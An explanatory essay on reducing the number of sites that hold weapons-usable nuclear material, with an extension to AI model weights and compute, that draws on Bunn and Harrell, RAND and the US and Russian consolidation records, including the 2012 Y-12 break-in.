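# Consolidating nuclear material, model weights and AI compute into fewer secured sites

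## What does consolidation mean, and what is it for?

Consolidation means reducing the number of places that hold a dangerous asset, either by moving it or by destroying unneeded stocks. The term comes from nuclear security. For decades governments have been removing the materials used in nuclear weapons from reactor halls, laboratories and bunkers, and strengthening security around what remains. Some researchers now recommend something similar for the files that contain the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the chips that train and run them.

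Bunn and Harrell (2012) estimated in *Consolidation* that the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons were in hundreds of buildings ("not thousands") across about 32 countries. Most of the material was in heavily guarded military stockpiles. The smaller civil stocks were often less well protected, particularly at research reactors. Well over 100 research and training reactors still ran on fuel that a bomb-maker could use.

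### The nuclear materials

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that matters most for weapons. Enrichment raises that share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, classifies uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). A bomb-maker would have to enrich LEU further before using it in a weapon but could use HEU as it is, although the 20 percent threshold is a convention and the material becomes more useful for weapons as enrichment rises. "Weapon-grade" usually means 90 percent or more, and Bunn and Harrell would give HEU below 40 percent a much lower priority for removal. Research reactors and some producers of medical isotopes use HEU, so some of it is kept at sites that have nothing to do with weapons.

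Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it in their uranium fuel. When that fuel comes out of a power reactor, plutonium makes up about 1 percent of a massive assembly, which is so radioactive that a thief standing a meter away would collapse from radiation sickness before completing the theft. Reprocessing removes this protection by chemically separating the plutonium from the waste products around it. The radiation from separated plutonium is too weak to stop anyone from carrying it away. Spent fuel from research reactors is harder to steal than separated plutonium but easier to steal than spent fuel from power reactors, because the assemblies are small and portable and soon cease to be radioactive enough to disable a thief.

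The protection these materials need depends mainly on the amount. International guidance sorts stocks into three categories, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has copied the table into its own rules. In the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, Category I, which requires the most protection, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of U-235 contained in HEU. Those thresholds are deliberately low. The Nagasaki bomb used roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium, but Bunn and Harrell point out that modern designs can use less and that thieves might combine material from several places. The table also allows irradiated fuel to drop one category while its radiation dose is high enough. Bunn and Harrell are wary of relying on radiation for protection because some terrorists now expect to die.

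### Models and chips

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model behaves. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference.

Training and inference both need AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Developers and cloud companies install these chips in data centers. Their computing capacity is usually called "compute". Because chips differ in power, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100, a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia.

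Training a model costs far more than running it, which is why the weights are worth stealing. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These models are old and prices have changed, but a thief who obtains the weights still avoids the whole cost of training. The thief then needs only suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure the developer fixes before training), some of which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

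Consolidating weights is quite different from consolidating chips, because weights are information and can be in many places at once, while a chip, like a canister of plutonium, is an object that can be in only one building at a time.

### Removal, relocation and outside watch

The word "consolidation" gets applied to operations that do different things to the risk.

Removal takes the asset out of a site for good. For example, a research reactor may switch to LEU fuel or shut down, then send its remaining HEU elsewhere. Better guards can make theft from that building less likely, but Bunn and Harrell stress that only removing the material brings the risk there to zero. Removal also ends the need to guard the building. By March 2012, twenty countries had cleared their territory of all weapons-usable material. The removed material remains a weapons risk until somebody destroys or converts it,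 for instance by blending HEU down to LEU.

Relocation keeps the asset in existence, and often in use, but at a site with better protection. The gain depends on how much better the new site is and on the journey, since every transport is an opportunity for theft. Bunn and Harrell accept a brief increase in risk during transport in exchange for a lasting reduction in risk, provided that both the transport and the destination are secure. Relocation may also take the asset abroad. The country where the store or data center is located is then the host state, regardless of who owns the contents, and it gains a say in what happens to them.

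Outside watch leaves the asset where it is and lets someone else check on it. This is not strictly consolidation, because the number of sites stays the same, but the same proposals often include it, either alongside relocation or instead of it. Under an IAEA voluntary offer agreement, for example, a state lists eligible facilities and the agency chooses which of them, or which parts of them, to check, and the material need not move. A declared site is a facility whose location and contents a state has reported to an inspectorate or to the other parties to an agreement.

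A single plan can combine relocation, monitoring and dismantlement. Bunn and Harrell wanted the United States and Russia each to gather thousands of nuclear weapons in secure storage, open that storage to monitoring by the other side, and commit the weapons to eventual dismantlement.

An AI company could likewise delete a copy of its weights, move a copy to a better-defended server, or let an outsider monitor the server where it already runs. Only the last closely resembles its nuclear counterpart. Deleting or moving one copy leaves any other copies where they are, whereas a kilogram of HEU that has left a reactor is no longer there.

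### Thieves, cheats and budgets

People also want consolidation for different reasons. One is to stop thieves, including employees who steal. Every site with weapons-usable material, and every shipment, gives one more group of insiders access to it and gives outsiders one more chance of finding a weak point. (Bunn and Harrell go further and argue that the number of sites matters more for theft than the quantity of material.)

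Another reason is to stop the holder from cheating on an agreement. A government that has promised not to build nuclear weapons might secretly use its civil material to make them, and one that has promised to limit AI training might continue it in a secret data center. Gathering the asset in a few declared sites might make such a breach easier to spot.

The third reason for consolidation is to save money. Each site needs roughly the same kinds of guards, barriers, alarms and vetting, so a state with fewer sites can buy better security for less. Bunn and Harrell also favor strict security rules partly because compliance is expensive, which gives operators who must pay to protect HEU properly a financial reason to give it up.

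These purposes often favor the same measures, but not always. If a state puts all its plutonium into one heavily guarded vault and keeps every foreigner out, the plutonium becomes harder to steal, but the state's treaty partners are no better able to tell what it is doing with it. Inspectors may know exactly what a store contains even though its fence is falling down. A finance ministry may prefer to close the most expensive site even if another site is more vulnerable. Whether consolidation works depends on which of these purposes it is meant to serve.

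### Why physical protection trusts the holder and safeguards do not

Nuclear specialists distinguish physical protection from safeguards. Physical protection is the guards, barriers, alarms and access rules that a holder uses against thieves and saboteurs. Safeguards are accounting and inspection by an outside body to check that the holder itself is not diverting material. The two terms are nearly synonyms in ordinary English, and officials in some countries use "safeguards" to mean security. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs warn in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security* that some states wrongly assume that material under international safeguards must also have adequate controls against theft.

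Physical protection makes sense only if the facility and the state holding the material want to keep it where it is. It includes safeguards against individual employees. A well-run facility has a two-person rule, so that nobody is ever alone with the material, and splits up duties so that no single worker controls a whole process. But the guards and alarms all answer to the facility or the state, so they will not stop a government that decides to take plutonium out of the vault for a bomb.

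Safeguards, by contrast, treat the state as the possible culprit, so somebody else has to do the checking. The IAEA tries to give other countries credible assurance that a state is keeping its commitments, and to deter the state from breaking them through the risk of early detection. Its inspectors do not guard anything. The Arms Control Association's *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves* traces this to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose drafters did not regard nuclear terrorism as a significant threat. The treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their nuclear activities.

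Safeguards and protection against theft use different methods because they are aimed at different suspects. According to Larsen and colleagues, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a quantity large enough to matter for a weapons program, and "timely" detection means within months, because a state needs time to turn diverted material into weapon components. Protection against theft aims to detect the loss of a few grams quickly enough to recover them.

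Security and IAEA safeguards also differ in how they account for material. Both divide a facility into accounting areas and compare the recorded amount of material in each with the measured amount. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF). Many small areas are best for security, because a discrepancy then points to a particular room and the person in charge of it. The IAEA needs to reach a conclusion about the state's inventory rather than identify a thief, so it can work with fewer and larger areas, perhaps treating an entire site as one. Larsen and colleagues conclude that good accounts kept for security will supply most of what safeguards reporting requires, while accounts kept only for safeguards will usually be too coarse for security.

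### Two starting points: 2010 and 2024

In April 2010, 47 national delegations met in Washington for the first of four Nuclear Security Summits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Their joint statement, the *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (White House, 2010), endorsed President Obama's call to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The participants agreed to promote measures to "secure, account for, and consolidate these materials, as appropriate", referring to highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. They also encouraged converting reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium fuel where technically and economically feasible.

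In the White House's accompanying *Work Plan of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit*, states promised only that they "will consider, where appropriate, the consolidation of national sites" with nuclear material, and the removal of material from facilities that no longer used it. These measures were voluntary, and each state remained responsible for security. The stated threat was terrorists and criminals. Outside experts could review a country's physical protection, but only at that country's request and as advisers. The summit therefore aimed to protect material from theft by removing or relocating it, and left the policing of governments to the existing safeguards system.

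RAND published the AI counterpart fourteen years later, in a report on protecting model weights that drew on interviews with 32 experts. Its urgent recommendations to the companies building the most advanced models included centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems, with controlled access and monitoring, and reducing the number of people authorized to access them. The reason is that a thief can take a less secure copy, however well a company defends its main one. The report also defined a scale of protection from Security Level 1 (SL1), which should hold off amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

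This advice also concerns physical protection. RAND wrote it for companies that want to keep their weights from being stolen or copied, and it gave no way for a rival government to check what a company was doing with its model. It also said little about geography, since a "limited number of systems" could occupy one building or several. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is closer to the nuclear idea of a few special sites, because it proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. Thieves might also want algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better training. RAND observes in another report that these are harder to centralize than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

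It is unclear how far the nuclear experience applies to AI. Using fewer sites may not always reduce theft, even of plutonium, and a policy that worked for metal may fail for model weights, which anyone with access can copy. Inspectors might find a few large sites easier to check than many small ones, or they might only learn more about the sites they are shown. Governments and companies would have to agree to give up control, and some country would have to accept the assets. It is also unclear what would happen to everyone else if one of the few remaining sites failed or its owner misused the assets.

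## When do fewer sites lower the risk of theft?

Bunn and Harrell argued for fewer sites on the grounds that a single terrorist bomb would be a catastrophe. A site with 1,000 nuclear weapons therefore poses nearly the same risk of theft as a site with ten, and 100 tons of plutonium in one place is not dramatically more dangerous than one ton. Bunn, Malin and colleagues add in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) that even ten tons is probably more than thieves could carry away, so another 90 tons in the same building makes little difference. A second building increases the risk more because it adds insiders and possible weak points.

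Removing material from a site does little to prevent theft until the site is nearly empty. Suppose a state keeps 500 kilograms of HEU at each of ten sites. If it removes 90 percent of the stock from every site, each still has 50 kilograms, far above the Category I threshold, and thieves still have ten places to try. If it instead empties nine of the sites, it removes the same 4,500 kilograms but leaves thieves only one place to try. Bunn and colleagues therefore measure progress by the share of sites cleared rather than the kilograms removed.

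Quantity matters more when each stock is too small for a bomb. If ten laboratories each have a tenth of what a bomb needs, thieves have to rob all ten. Moving the material to a new store would let them get enough in one theft, but moving it to a store that already holds enough for a bomb creates no new target.

The quantity of material also matters at sites that process it rather than just store it. Nearly all the confirmed thefts of HEU and plutonium involved powders and other bulk forms, apparently from processing plants. Measurements at such plants are never exact, and Bunn and colleagues think it is very difficult to confirm that a few kilograms have not gone missing from a plant that handles tons a year. For example, if measurements were accurate to within 0.5 percent, the uncertainty would be about 5 kilograms for a plant that processed one ton a year and 50 kilograms for one that processed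 ten. Merging several plants into one therefore leaves fewer places to watch, but it also makes it easier for a patient insider to hide a theft unless the measurements improve.

### If every site carries its own risk

A simple model with invented numbers gives a sense of how much the number of sites could matter. Suppose a country has n sites, each with the same probability p of losing a bomb's worth of material in a given year. Suppose also that the sites are independent, so that a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. Each site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

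1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site independently has a 0.1 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.5 percent with 100 sites and 1.0 percent with ten. Over a decade, the chances are 63 percent and 9.5 percent.

In this model, cutting 100 sites to ten lowers the total risk of theft unless the yearly risk at each remaining site rises about tenfold, to roughly 1 percent. The risk at each site may rise somewhat, because a bigger site may need more staff and deliveries, but a tenfold increase seems unlikely at a site that is also getting better guards. A government that kept all 100 sites open would have to make each one ten times safer to get the same result.

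The 0.1 percent figure can be roughly checked against known cases. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, counted about 20 well-documented cases of theft or smuggling of HEU or plutonium between 1992 and 2011, or about one a year. If the material was in some 500 buildings, the yearly rate was about 0.2 percent per building. Several of the cases involved less than a gram, so the rate for a bomb's worth should be much lower, but some thefts have probably never become known. The comparison does not depend much on the exact figure. As long as p is small, the total risk is close to n times p, so ten sites carry about a tenth of the risk of 100.

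The comparison depends on the sites being alike. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 sites are weak, with a yearly risk of 0.9 percent each, and the other 90 are strong, with a risk of 0.01 percent each. The total is again about 9.5 percent. A government that closed all 90 strong sites would reduce it only to 8.6 percent, whereas closing the ten weak ones would reduce it to 0.9 percent.

### If thieves choose the weakest site

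The assumption that each site has a fixed risk is also questionable because ten times as many sites would not lead to ten times as many theft attempts. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) criticized earlier models in which the risk grew in proportion to the number of facilities or the quantity of material. Very few terrorist groups both want a nuclear bomb and are capable of getting one, and they will make only a few attempts.

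Bunn therefore started from the number of attempts to obtain a nuclear weapon or material. His numerical example has two groups, each with a 30 percent chance of trying in a given year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. A group may attack a site from outside, recruit an insider, buy stolen material or ask a government for material. Bunn weighted each route by how likely the group is to choose it and to succeed, which gave a 20 percent chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material. He then assumed a 40 percent chance that the group could turn this into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance that it could deliver and detonate the bomb. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 5.6 percent chance that an attempt ends in a detonation. The yearly risk of nuclear terrorism is then 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or about 3.4 percent, which compounds to 29 percent over ten years.

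Bunn presented these inputs as one plausible set and cited informed estimates of the ten-year risk to a major city ranging from 1 to 50 percent, so the 29 percent figure should carry little weight. The model's structure is more useful. It does not include the number of sites, so closing a site lowers the risk only if it makes an attempt less likely to happen or to succeed.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a group attempts a theft, and an attempt would succeed 20 percent of the time at any of 100 sites. The yearly risk is 2 percent. If the government closes 90 of these equally strong sites, the group goes to one of the other ten and the risk is still 2 percent. Now suppose an attempt at one of the 100 sites would succeed 60 percent of the time. A group that knows this will go there, and the risk is 6 percent. Closing that site brings the risk down to 2 percent, while closing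 90 of the stronger ones leaves it at 6 percent. If the government closes the weak site and spends the money it saves on halving the chance of success at the remaining sites, the risk falls to 1 percent.

Closing the stronger sites makes a theft attempt more likely to succeed, even if thieves don't know which site is weakest. If an attempt would succeed 10 percent of the time at half the sites and 50 percent of the time at the other half, a group that picks a site at random would succeed 30 percent of the time. If the stronger half closed, the group would succeed 50 percent of the time.

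Economists who study defense against terrorism have reached similar conclusions about targets in general. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models a defender who divides spending among several targets and an attacker who observes this and then chooses one. The attacker picks the target where the value it places on success, multiplied by the probability of success, is highest. Protecting one target therefore pushes attacks toward others. Bier found that a target can even be "too secure", meaning that protecting it less would draw attackers away from something the defender values more.

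Every site with enough material for a bomb is worth about the same to a group that wants only one, so the group will target the site where it is most likely to succeed. If a government builds an excellent vault but leaves a bomb's worth of plutonium in a weak building, it has done little to prevent the most likely theft.

### Why the number of sites still matters

No two sites are equally secure, and each site's security changes from month to month as alarms break and guards get bored. Suppose that at any moment each site has a 2 percent chance of a serious lapse that its managers have not noticed. The chance that at least one site has such a lapse is 87 percent with 100 sites and 18 percent with ten. A group that can find the lapse benefits from having more places to look. Bunn argues in his 2006 paper that more facilities and more journeys raise the chance that security somewhere is poor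 enough for terrorists to overcome.

Having fewer sites can also lower the risk of theft by insiders. Bunn found no confirmed case in which terrorists attacked a nuclear site or transport from outside with the clear aim of stealing weapons or material, and none of the confirmed successful thefts seems to have been a terrorist group's idea. In the known cases, the thieves were insiders or had help from them. An employee tempted to steal usually does so where he works, rather than comparing the defenses of 100 sites. The model of independent sites therefore fits this kind of theft better, and closing even a fairly strong site helps if fewer people end up with access. If 100 sites with 50 such people each are replaced by ten with 200 each, the total falls from 5,000 to 2,000. If all 5,000 move with the material, the number of potential thieves stays the same.

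Fewer sites also make good security affordable. Suppose the yearly chance of an attempted theft is still 10 percent, and an upgrade lowers an attempt's chance of success from 20 to 10 percent. Every site needs the upgrade, because thieves would otherwise target one without it. Upgrading them all cuts the yearly risk of theft from 2 to 1 percent, whether there are 100 sites or ten. At an invented price of $20 million per site per year, the upgrade costs $2 billion a year for 100 sites and $200 million for ten.

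Bier extends this reasoning to conclude that, with enough equally attractive targets, the best policy is to protect none of them, because the chance of an attack on any one is too small to justify the cost of protecting it. This may be right for bridges or small water systems, but it does not hold for 100 nuclear sites if Bunn's assumptions are anywhere near correct. In his example, a successful theft carries an expected loss of more than $1 trillion, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of one is worth over $10 billion a year. Bier also treats the number of targets as fixed, but a government with surplus plutonium can reduce it.

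Some of the savings can go to border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations as well as guards and fences. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers this kind of spending, which protects every site at once if it succeeds. Removing material also avoids a dilemma described in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007). Extra spending on a site that the defender knows is especially vulnerable may alert the attacker to the weakness, but the attacker can't exploit that weakness once the material is gone.

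Better security may also discourage attempts. In Bier's model, attackers do not attack if they expect to gain less than they would give up or risk by doing so. Bunn supposes, for example, that upgrades reduce the number of attempts by a fifth, halve the success rate of thefts by outsiders and insiders, and reduce the success of black-market purchases by 40 percent. Together, these changes lower the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent. But he warns that a determined group may respond by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, in which case the remaining sites will need more protection than a simple upgrade provides.

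Bier argues that a central authority should decide which sites to close, because separate owners each try to push the danger onto the others and together spend too much. The nuclear record supports having a central authority, but not for that reason. Bunn's history of American nuclear security in *Beyond Crises* is mostly about operators who spent too little and resisted each new requirement. Before 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the industry, set no rules for how private companies should protect weapons-usable material, because it assumed they would look after something so valuable. But a company that loses HEU loses only what the metal is worth, and the rest of the harm may fall on a city. Operators with so little at stake are unlikely to close their weakest sites unless someone forces or pays them to.

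### The risk of the move

Bunn and Harrell think material is most vulnerable to open, violent attack during transport, because it lacks the layers of protection that a fixed site can have. How long a move takes to offset this brief risk depends on how large the risk is and how much the move lowers the risk of theft each year afterward.

Suppose a shipment has a 0.05 percent chance of ending in theft, and moving the material removes a risk of 0.1 percent a year at the old site. The move then takes six months to offset the risk of the shipment. This assumes that the added material does not make theft from the new site more likely, which is reasonable if the site already has a large stock. If the material goes instead to a new store with a yearly risk of 0.08 percent, the move lowers the risk by only 0.02 percentage points a year and takes two and a half years to offset the risk of the shipment.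 If the move needs five shipments, it takes twelve and a half years, and by then the old site might have closed anyway.

Consolidation can also create a permanent need for shipments. A state might store all its fresh reactor fuel centrally and send each reactor a delivery every three months. If each delivery carries a 0.05 percent risk of theft, transport adds about 0.2 percent a year for each reactor. That is twice the 0.1 percent risk the state was trying to remove, and the reactor still has fuel on site. Bunn and Harrell therefore favor locating operations that exchange material together. They also favor shipments of less than a Category I quantity, which require more journeys but limit what thieves could get by seizing one load.

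These risks can change, because a group may attack the convoy if both buildings are too well defended. Bier observes that attackers have trouble adapting to defenses for short-lived events, since they may not be able to observe those defenses until shortly beforehand. A single unannounced shipment should therefore be harder to attack than a regular delivery.

### Failures that sites share

The model of independent sites leaves out failures that affect every site at once. Sites may share an alarm supplier, a flawed vetting procedure or a guard contractor. Suppose one contractor guards every site and has a 0.5 percent chance each year of failing badly enough for a theft to succeed somewhere. With the earlier risk of 0.1 percent per site, the total annual risk is 10.0 percent for 100 sites, 1.5 percent for ten and 0.6 percent for one. The government cannot get the total below 0.5 percent by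 closing sites unless it also reduces the risk from the contractor.

Consolidation may introduce the shared weakness, for example if 100 sites had many different contractors and the remaining ten have only one. That contractor would have to fail in about 8.6 percent of years to cancel the gain from consolidating, which seems unlikely. But later stages of consolidation reduce the risk much less. Going from ten sites to five lowers it by only half a percentage point in this example, and a new shared failure with a yearly chance of 0.5 percent would cancel that reduction.

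The most important thing sites share is probably their country's security rules. Bunn's 2006 paper suggests that security within a country tends to cluster around what those rules require. If so, closing half the sites in a country with weak rules leaves the other half about as weak as before. To fix that, the government would have to either tighten the rules or send the material abroad.

Shared weaknesses can also last a long time. In 1985 the US Department of Energy formed a team to review security at all its nuclear facilities. According to Bunn, the team found many kinds of vulnerabilities and made 94 recommendations, which the department spent an estimated $1.5 billion carrying out. Within a few years security budgets were falling again. POGO, an American watchdog group, complained that the public mostly learned of failed security tests in the weapons complex when worried insiders revealed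 them. Realistic tests by people who do not work for the contractor are an obvious remedy, and Bunn credits testing programs and outside reviews with several improvements made without a disaster to prompt them.

### Which closures are worth making

The case for closing a site is strongest when the site is among the least secure, all its weapons-usable material is removed, and that material goes to a store that already has a large stock and strong protection. Under both ways of modeling theft, closing such a site lowers the risk, and the reduction soon outweighs the risk added by transport. How secure a site is depends on the local threat as well as its physical protection. Bunn and Harrell point out that security good enough for Canada might not be good enough for Pakistan.

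The case for closing a site with ordinary security is less clear. Closing it is worthwhile if fewer people will have access, or if the government spends the savings on the remaining sites or on intelligence. The risk may hardly change if the staff move with the material and the finance ministry keeps the money.

Some closures would make theft more likely. A government should not close its well-protected sites first just because their managers are the most cooperative, or combine stocks that are each too small for a bomb into one that is large enough. It also should not set up a central store that depends on frequent deliveries, unless it can make those deliveries safer than the sites the store replaces.

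## What did consolidation achieve in the United States and Russia?

More than four-fifths of the world's HEU and separated plutonium is in the United States and Russia, which also have the most sites to clear, according to Bunn and colleagues. When the Cold War ended, both countries had far more of this material than they needed. The United States later emptied several major sites. Russia got rid of far more material than the United States did but emptied hardly any sites.

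### Clearing the American laboratories

The US Department of Energy, which manages the country's nuclear weapons complex, kept weapons-usable nuclear material at 13 laboratories and plants in about 2005, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*. By March 2012, Bunn and Harrell report, the department had cleared the material from dozens of buildings and several entire sites. Rocky Flats, a plant that made plutonium parts for weapons, had closed and become a park. Sandia National Laboratory had given up all its weapons-usable material. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had shipped out 90 percent of its stock, and the rest was due to leave that year.

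NNSA planned to consolidate HEU and plutonium into a few buildings at five sites. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee would process all the HEU, and Los Alamos in New Mexico and Savannah River in South Carolina would process all the plutonium. The other two sites were the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles weapons, and the Device Assembly Facility in Nevada. The drop from 13 sites to five somewhat overstates the change, because a few Energy Department sites outside NNSA, such as Idaho National Laboratory, also kept material that needed strict protection.

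The Nevada facility took in material from three laboratories. The government had built it to assemble nuclear weapons for testing, so it was already highly secure. Hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU came from one area of Los Alamos, where the department had decided it could not protect the material at a reasonable cost. The HEU had fueled four critical assemblies. These are small research reactors that barely sustain a chain reaction, so their fuel never becomes radioactive enough to deter a thief. Livermore sent tens of kilograms from another critical assembly, and Sandia sent the fuel from a pulse reactor, which produces short bursts of neutrons to test how equipment would withstand a nuclear blast.

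These closures were the kind most worth making, but the receiving site also needed money. The Project On Government Oversight wanted the government to spend $90 million on more guards and better training in Nevada as the material arrived.

### Rules that made dispersal expensive

Bunn and Harrell attribute the American consolidation in substantial part to the cost of security rules introduced after the September 11 attacks. From 2008, guards at sites with weapons-usable material had to be able to defeat an attacking force more than three times as large as before 2001 and armed with deadlier weapons. Every site that kept such material would have to pay for this protection, even if it no longer had a use for the material.

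The Project On Government Oversight estimated that clearing Livermore, Sandia and the Los Alamos area would save a little over $1 billion. Its total for the whole complex, including changes at Y-12, was nearly $3 billion over three years. If the estimates for the three laboratories cover the same period, they come to about $340 million a year. The group was campaigning for these closures, so its figures might be too high. But Bunn and Harrell later reported that consolidation was saving hundreds of millions of dollars a year in security and safety costs across the complex.

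Something similar had happened in the late 1970s, when American regulators began requiring operators to defend against a "design basis threat", a specified type of attack that a site's security must be able to defeat. Bunn and Harrell say this led to a dramatic fall in the number of facilities using HEU and plutonium.

Rules alone probably would not have been enough to consolidate the material. Many of the American sites no longer needed it, so they lost little by giving it up. Scientists who still wanted to use it resisted. Los Alamos was supposed to clear its critical assembly area by the end of 2005, but it pressed to continue work there, which would have delayed the move by at least six months.

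Operators have less reason to consolidate material when security is cheap, as a Japanese example shows. In 2006 Bunn visited a reactor that had more than eight kilograms of separated plutonium, received years earlier for experiments that nobody ever funded. Guarding it would have cost millions of dollars a year in the United States, but in Japan the cost was so low that nobody had bothered to move the plutonium to a large store elsewhere on the same nuclear site.

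### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the United States.

In the early hours of July 28, 2012, three trespassers got through the fences around Y-12's main HEU store and defaced the outside of the building before any guard saw them in person, but they did not get inside. They were an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*).

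The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General opened an inquiry within days. Its report, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), blamed the breach on "multiple system failures on several levels". Guards responded badly to alarms, important equipment had gone unrepaired for months, and staff misunderstood their procedures.

Many of these failures came from the way the government managed the site. One contractor ran the alarms and other security systems, while another supplied the guards, and the two had different priorities. Federal officials knew the repair backlog was growing but believed they could not order the contractor to clear it as long as the contractor had identified the problems and put temporary measures in place. NNSA based its ratings of the site on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments.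 Before the break-in, senior officials regarded Y-12 as one of the best-performing sites in the complex.

Money was also a factor. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. Headquarters officials said this was because the site was shrinking and its technology was improving. The guard contractor reduced patrols and planned to cut 70 staff, but dropped the staff cuts after the break-in. Meanwhile, an $85 million program to install new security systems took maintenance workers away from repairing the old ones. The government was therefore already saving money on a smaller site before it had made sure that security there was working.

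The activists never encountered the defenses inside the building, so the episode does not show whether thieves could have stolen any HEU. But the site's outer defenses were much weaker than its large budget and high ratings had suggested.

NNSA temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 and gave the main contractor 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). It also put the guards under that contractor, so that one organization was responsible for both people and equipment. Even then, the site was hard to check. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that a visiting inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, and officials had to rewrite the test.

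### Russia blended down HEU but kept its sites

Podvig (2009) estimated in *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* that Russia had about 950 tons of HEU and 145 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 30 percent. The armed forces had much of this in warheads and submarine fuel, which are easy to count. Rosatom, the state corporation that runs weapons production and the civil nuclear industry, was responsible for about 500 tons of the HEU and 90 tons of the plutonium. Its material was spread across many sites, much of it in bulk form.

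Russia shrank its nuclear weapons industry. It stopped assembling and dismantling weapons at two of its four plants and shut down its last three plutonium production reactors, which had used about 600 kilograms of weapon-grade highly enriched uranium a year. Podvig attributes most of Rosatom's consolidation to the economic pressures of the 1990s, which had eased by the time he wrote.

Russia also agreed in 1993 to blend down 500 tons of HEU from dismantled weapons and sell the resulting LEU to the United States as fuel for power reactors. By mid-2008 it had done this with about 340 tons. But the work was spread across five closed cities (towns with restricted access, built around nuclear plants), and the HEU had to be shipped between them. The ministry then in charge set this up when the sales were an important source of income for its enterprises. By 2009 the money went to the central government,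 but the shipments continued. Podvig suggested doing most or all of the conversion and blending in one or two cities, which would also allow Russia to clear HEU from an enrichment plant.

A smaller program, Material Consolidation and Conversion, was supposed to reduce the number of sites. The United States paid Russia to collect surplus HEU, apparently from civilian facilities, and blend it down. By late 2011 the program had eliminated about 13.5 tons, enough for 540 warheads if an average Russian warhead contains 25 kilograms of HEU, as Podvig assumes. Yet Bunn and Harrell knew of only one civilian site that had given up all its HEU, the Krylov Shipbuilding Research Institute, which gave up the last of it in 2006. Podvig counted 21 organizations in Russia, nearly all of them research institutes, that still had HEU-fueled reactors, whether operating or closed.

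The two countries were far apart by early 2012, as Bunn and Harrell's figures show:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| HEU-fueled research and training reactors | Just under 20 | About 60 |
| HEU-fueled critical assemblies | 6, at two sites | About 27 |
| HEU-fueled pulse reactors | 1 in operation | About 15 |
| Buildings with HEU or separated plutonium | A few, at five sites (NNSA's goal for its own complex) | More than 200 |

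### Why Russian institutes held on to their HEU

Russian institutes had little to gain financially from giving up HEU. In 2007, Bunn asked a manager at the Krylov institute how much it would save on security by eliminating its HEU, and the manager replied "zero". Russian rules would require the same security even if the institute used only LEU. The Interior Ministry also often paid most of the cost of the troops guarding nuclear sites. Podvig observed that Rosatom therefore did not bear the full cost of securing its material, and recommended that it should.

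By some reports, Russian workers received higher pay for handling dangerous materials, so removing HEU could mean a pay cut. Workers also feared for their jobs. At one site with some 10,000 employees, only a few worked at the main research reactor, but an employee told Bunn and Harrell in 2011 that closing the reactor would be "the end" for the site, and the director reportedly agreed.

Operators of critical assemblies and pulse reactors had another reason not to convert to LEU. These facilities use so little fuel that the original load can last indefinitely, so converting would mean buying fuel they otherwise would not need. Ordinary research reactors need new fuel from time to time, which gives suppliers a chance to insist on LEU.

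Several institutions managed Russia's reactors, so no single body could easily overrule these interests. The atomic energy ministry agreed in the 1990s to review which research reactors the country needed, but never did so. When Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in 2005 to work on converting research reactors to LEU, Russia insisted on adding "in third countries", which exempted reactors in both Russia and the United States. By 2012 Russia had agreed to study converting eight of its own reactors but had not converted any. In March of that year the Foreign Ministry argued that Russia did not need to consolidate its weapons and material because they were all well guarded.

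The evidence about motives comes from a few interviews and secondhand reports, and Russia and the United States differ in many ways besides their security rules. Still, Russian managers responded to costs when they had to pay them. In 2008 the head of Rosatom complained, probably with some exaggeration, that Russia's largest nuclear fuel plant used 100 times the floor space and 10 times the staff of comparable Western plants. By 2011 the plant was moving all its HEU work into one building.

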